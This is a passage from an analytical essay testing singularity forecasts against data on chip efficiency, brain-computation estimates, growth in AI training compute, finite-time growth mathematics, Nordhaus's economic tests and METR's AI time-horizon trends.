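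(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance of the circuit and t is much longer than RC. A circuit that switches ten times more slowly therefore loses a tenth of the energy per operation. But it also does a tenth of the work, so matching the original speed takes ten times as many circuits. With the H100's costs, the buyer would save $2,700 on electricity and spend another $270,000 on chips. Reversible computing makes sense only if transistors become very cheap compared with power, so it depends on the trend that seems to have stalled first.

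There are also technical obstacles. Markov doubts that reversible logic would save much in conventional chips, because so much of their energy goes to wires and repeaters. Researchers have built superconducting circuits that use less than Landauer's minimum, but these work at 4 kelvin and have not been scaled up. Erik DeBenedictis, a supercomputing researcher, was more hopeful. He argued in MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014) that a convincing demonstration would make any end to efficiency gains "a matter of choice not technology", but said he didn't know of a single person with funding to work on it. At least one start-up, Vaire Computing, has since raised money for reversible chips, but nobody sells a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones.

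### Gains without smaller transistors

Computers can still get faster even if transistors stop shrinking. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) point to improvements in software, algorithms and hardware architecture. They expect large gains, but say these will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

The best-known example in the 2020 paper "There's Plenty of Room at the Top" is a program that multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. A simple version in the programming language Python took about seven hours. A version in C, a language closer to the hardware, was 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among the computer's 18 processor cores, arranging the data to suit its memory and using its special instructions for arithmetic cut the time to 0.41 seconds. The final version was almost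 63,000 times as fast as the first on the same machine, a gain of about 16 doublings. At two years per doubling, Moore's law would take about 32 years to produce the same gain.

But the fast version already used about 40 percent of the machine's peak speed, so further rewriting could make the same calculation at most 2.5 times as fast. Engineers had already tuned most of the programs that matter to big AI companies, so those programs had much less room to improve than the Python program did. Each program also has to be rewritten separately, whereas smaller transistors used to speed up all of them at once.

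A better algorithm can beat this limit by doing less arithmetic. The gains are hard to predict, since there may be no progress on a problem for decades and then a large improvement. Some problems leave little room for improvement. Markov notes that the best methods for multiplying very long numbers take only slightly longer than reading the numbers, which every method must do.

Specialized hardware is the third source. Markov cites circuits that simulate molecules 100 times faster than general-purpose computers and others that decode video 500 times more efficiently. A company can switch to specialized hardware only once for each task, and only if enough people need the task to pay for a new design. AI hardware is already largely specialized. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, which would be about ten times as many as bare multipliers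 need. Removing all of that overhead would yield three or four doublings, but some of it must stay to supply the multipliers with data and instructions. Shorter numbers offer even less, since designers can halve a 4-bit number only twice more before reaching a single bit.

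## What it takes to get from cheap calculation to a singularity

Silicon chips can still improve enough to make a cheap machine that does 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain. But published estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of ten million, and even a machine that matched the correct figure would still need software.

### How fast a brain calculates

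In his 1998 paper, Moravec based his figure of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, on an estimate of the speed of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because engineers had already written programs that do some of its work.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges and movement in its own small patch of the image.
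2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million for a whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
Multiplying this by 100,000, because the brain is that much larger, is the shakiest step. For *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons and reached 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹².

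Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

Kurzweil's 2005 book adds two more brain regions. A program that located sounds as well as people do needed 10¹¹ calculations per second and did the work of about 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸, which gives 10¹⁵. He used 10¹⁶ to be conservative. These figures are for imitating what each region does. Modelling every connection between neurons would take more, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* multiplies it out:

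10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals a second × 10³ calculations per signal = 10¹⁹

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) also multiplies the number of signals by the operations needed for each one, but he thinks neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second, not 100. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, matching the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is probably enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

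He also finds that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict its signals use at least 10,000 times as many operations as Moravec allowed, which would put the whole brain at 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because the networks may be wasteful.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature at 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

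| Estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974, from switching operations | 10¹² |
| Moravec, 1988, from the retina, by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998, from the retina, by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, imitating each region | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, modelling every connection | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Kurzweil argued that this uncertainty hardly matters. He wrote that if his estimate were 1,000 times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. But a factor of 1,000 is ten doublings, so an eight-year delay requires a doubling every ten months or less. That pace comes from his accelerating formula, which has failed since 2010. At the rates chipmakers have achieved, the delays would be much longer.

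| Doubling time | Error of 1,000 | Error of a million | Error of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2005 | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| 16 months (his own data, 2005–2023) | 13 years | 27 years | 40 years |
| 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 17 years | 34 years | 51 years |
| 3.7 years (GPUs, 2015–2022) | 37 years | 74 years | 111 years |

Carlsmith's range alone spans a factor of 10,000, which is 18 years of progress at the second rate and 49 at the last.

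In 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's range for the computation needed to match the human brain. About $100,000 worth of GPUs could do 10¹⁵, but neither system had the abilities of a person.

### Allen's objection and what happened to it

In an early talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil conceded that without the right software, a machine as fast as a brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator". Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article for Technology Review that this software would not arrive in time.

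AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways the software for human-level AI could be developed: through a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045. Neuroscience would have to speed up enormously, and he thought it more likely to slow down, because the more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. He called this the complexity brake. AI Impacts attributes much of his dispute with Kurzweil to this point, because Kurzweil believes that understanding grows exponentially, in line with hardware.

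Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software improves exponentially too. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The gain from algorithms amounts to a doubling of speed every year, but programmers already knew how to solve this problem, while Allen was worried about abilities that no program had.

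Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit into the genome, which he puts at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. This limits the size of the design but doesn't make it easy to find. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and much of an adult brain's ability comes from years of experience.

A decade before Allen, Lanier made a similar objection in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge. He called software brittle because it breaks before it bends, and pointed out that the problems processors have to solve grow along with the processors.

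The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to applying Moore's law to the study of the mind at all. His example in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) is devices that send signals directly from the brain to a computer. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts extended the trend to predict that they would match the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that reaching that speed would require a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to brain processes.

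He was right to doubt the date. But in 2023 two research teams reported decoding attempted speech from implanted electrodes at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. Their neural networks learned the relation between brain signals and speech from recordings, without anyone having to explain it first.

Allen's argument fared similarly. He was right about neuroscience. In 2006 Kurzweil predicted that researchers would work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years, and they are still far from doing so. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. But Allen also argued that advanced AI software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and for a wide range of tasks it did not. Language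 models learn to write prose and computer programs from huge numbers of examples, using methods that owe little to recent brain research. Allen's forecast was about 2045, so it cannot yet be judged.

In 1998, Moravec expected robots to learn most of their content from examples. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would process the training data, and manufacturers would copy the result into many robots. Developers now train and distribute language models in much the same way.

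### Where the growth in AI computing came from

If an AI system has to be trained, a machine fast enough to run it isn't enough to create it. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games in training. A brain that did 10¹⁵ operations per second would do about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 was still far from matching a person at everything.

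Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of that growth. If the recent 1.49-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar held for the whole period, the cost of the largest training runs must have grown about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that better methods also cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year.

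| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.49 | About 15% |
| More spending | 3.4 | About 45% |
| Better methods | 3 | About 40% |
| All three multiplied | 15 | |

The trend that Moravec and Kurzweil charted therefore accounts for about a seventh of the growth. Cheap hardware mattered more than this suggests, because nobody could have afforded such training at 1990s prices. But anyone who forecast AI progress from price-performance alone would have expected far less growth in recent years.

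Growth in spending contributes the most and is the hardest to sustain. If the cost kept growing at this rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $400 billion in five years. If spending stayed constant, the yearly growth factor would fall from 15 to about 4.5. It could fall further, because developers use a lot of expensive hardware to find and test better methods.

### Why an exponential curve has no special point

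Even if AI abilities keep growing exponentially, the curve doesn't contain a singularity. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). An exponential curve drawn on a linear scale seems to have a bend, but the bend's position depends on where the vertical axis ends. If the axis ends at a million, the curve seems to take off shortly before it reaches a million, and if the axis ends at a billion, the bend appears about ten doublings later. At every date, past growth looks slow and future growth looks steep, so the singularity always appears near.

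Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He said his metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer can hardly see past the boundary. A smooth curve can also have sudden effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the network's growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, although the two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart.

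This is a good answer to Kelly, but it means the date comes from a threshold and not from the curve. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If he had chosen a factor of a thousand, the date would have been twenty doublings earlier, or about 2025 at the yearly doubling he assumed. Nothing in the computing data favors either number. Good's threshold, a machine that can design better machines than people can, is much less arbitrary, but charts of hardware prices don't show where it lies.

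### When growth reaches infinity

A finite-time singularity would supply a date without any threshold. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the general form

dW/dt = W^a

where W is knowledge, or any other quantity that adds to its own growth. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is W^(a − 1). If a is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever W doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the rest take a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. All of them together take two years, and W is then infinite. If a is 1, every doubling takes equally long, and if a is less than 1, each takes longer than the last. W becomes infinite at a definite date only if a is greater than 1.

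Shrinking doubling times alone don't produce a singularity. In the double exponential growth that Kurzweil prefers, successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 years, and so on. The sum of these times grows slowly but without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time.

If W is now growing at the rate g, the solution for any a other than 1 is

W = W₀ × [1 − (a − 1)gt]^(−1/(a − 1))

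When a is greater than 1, the bracket reaches zero after 1/(g(a − 1)) years. For a quantity that now grows by 3 percent a year, the results are as follows.

| Value of a | Years until W is infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never |
| 1.01 | 3,300 |
| 1.1 | 330 |
| 1.5 | 67 |
| 2 | 33 |

A small error in *a* can therefore move the date by centuries or remove it altogether. Good past data don't solve this problem. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of world population and found a value of *a* close to 2. Their article in *Science* put the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, as families had fewer children. The formula gives about 63 billion people for 2024, nearly eight times the real number.

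Data from the chip industry give a rough estimate of *a* for machines that improve machines. By Bloom and his colleagues' figures, research effort had to grow by 7 percent a year to keep chip density growing by 35 percent a year. Effort had to grow a fifth as fast as density just to offset the increasing difficulty, which lowers *a* by 0.2. With a fixed number of human researchers, *a* is 0.8 and growth slows down. If computers did all the research, and their effective number rose in proportion to computing power, *a* would be 1.8.

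For a to exceed 1, research effort has to rise faster than the 0.2 power of computing power, so a thousandfold gain in computing would have to increase research effort more than fourfold. This is a modest requirement, which gives Good's argument some quantitative support. But with a at 1.8 and growth at 35 percent, the formula reaches infinity in 3.6 years, and the industry can take that long to build one factory. The formula leaves out construction time, slow experiments and the energy limits of silicon, any of which could stop the acceleration early.

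### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

Feedback this strong should eventually show up in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015, published in 2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate without limit.

Whether cheaper computing leads to a singularity depends mainly on how easily information can replace other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy less than twice as much, they spend less on it in total, and slow-improving goods and services such as housing and haircuts make up more of the economy. If they buy more than twice as much, computing's share of spending rises. Over time, the fastest-improving part of the economy then becomes the largest, and overall growth speeds up.

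Nordhaus derived seven tests from this idea, including whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on information, whether productivity and wage growth are accelerating, and whether capital earns a growing share of national income. Five of the seven tests failed. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock, but at the rates he measured, both would need about a century to reach the levels a singularity requires. He concluded in both versions that the singularity is not near.

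Both versions came out before the surge in AI spending that began in 2023. The productivity test would probably still fail, because American labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than around 2000.

Tests like these can detect a gradual approach to a singularity but could easily miss a sudden one. With a = 2, an economy growing by 3 percent a year would be growing by 4.3 percent ten years later, which statisticians would notice. But if machines could not replace workers until they could do nearly all of a job, the statistics might change little until shortly before the acceleration.

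### Time horizons as the new trend line

Since 2025 many forecasters have used a chart of what AI systems can do instead of a chart of hardware. METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

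METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts, as the next table shows. Its last two columns extend each rate from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month of work (167 hours) and a year of work (2,000 hours).

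| Start of the data | Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

In March 2026 METR corrected its model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent but moves the dates by only a month or two. Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time fall between the extremes. In May the UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and in June the AI company Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

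METR ran short of long tasks at about the same time. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its present tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that take people more than two days of work. Paying three experts $100 an hour to do one new month-long task would cost about $50,000, and a good estimate needs dozens of tasks. The trend may have continued since then, but METR can't confirm it with its present tasks.

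Some of the old objections don't apply to this chart, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's speed or a common scale for adding machines and microchips. Allen's objection is also much weaker here, because a model can't finish a programming task unless its software is good enough.

The trend still depends on which tasks and models are selected. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can often check, while much human work involves vague goals, other people or physical skill. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software may have a much shorter one in other work. The trend line also follows the best models of each date, as Kurzweil's best-machine rule does, so it doesn't show how well ordinary models perform. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers.

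The choice between 196 days and 89 days resembles the choice Nagy and colleagues faced with computing data. A single accelerating curve and two straight lines joined around 2024 fit the same points but give very different forecasts. The record also covers only seven years, and for much of that time spending on training more than tripled each year. If spending levels off, the time horizon will probably grow more slowly, even if computing keeps getting cheaper at the usual rate.

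Kelly's objection applies as well, because nothing in the trend marks 167 hours or 2,000 hours as the point at which AI could take over its own development. But while infinite computing power is physically impossible, a model would have an infinite time horizon if its chance of success stayed above 50 percent however long the task was. A curve that reaches infinity at a definite date could therefore be a sensible forecast for time horizons, though nobody can fit one reliably without tasks that take people weeks or months.
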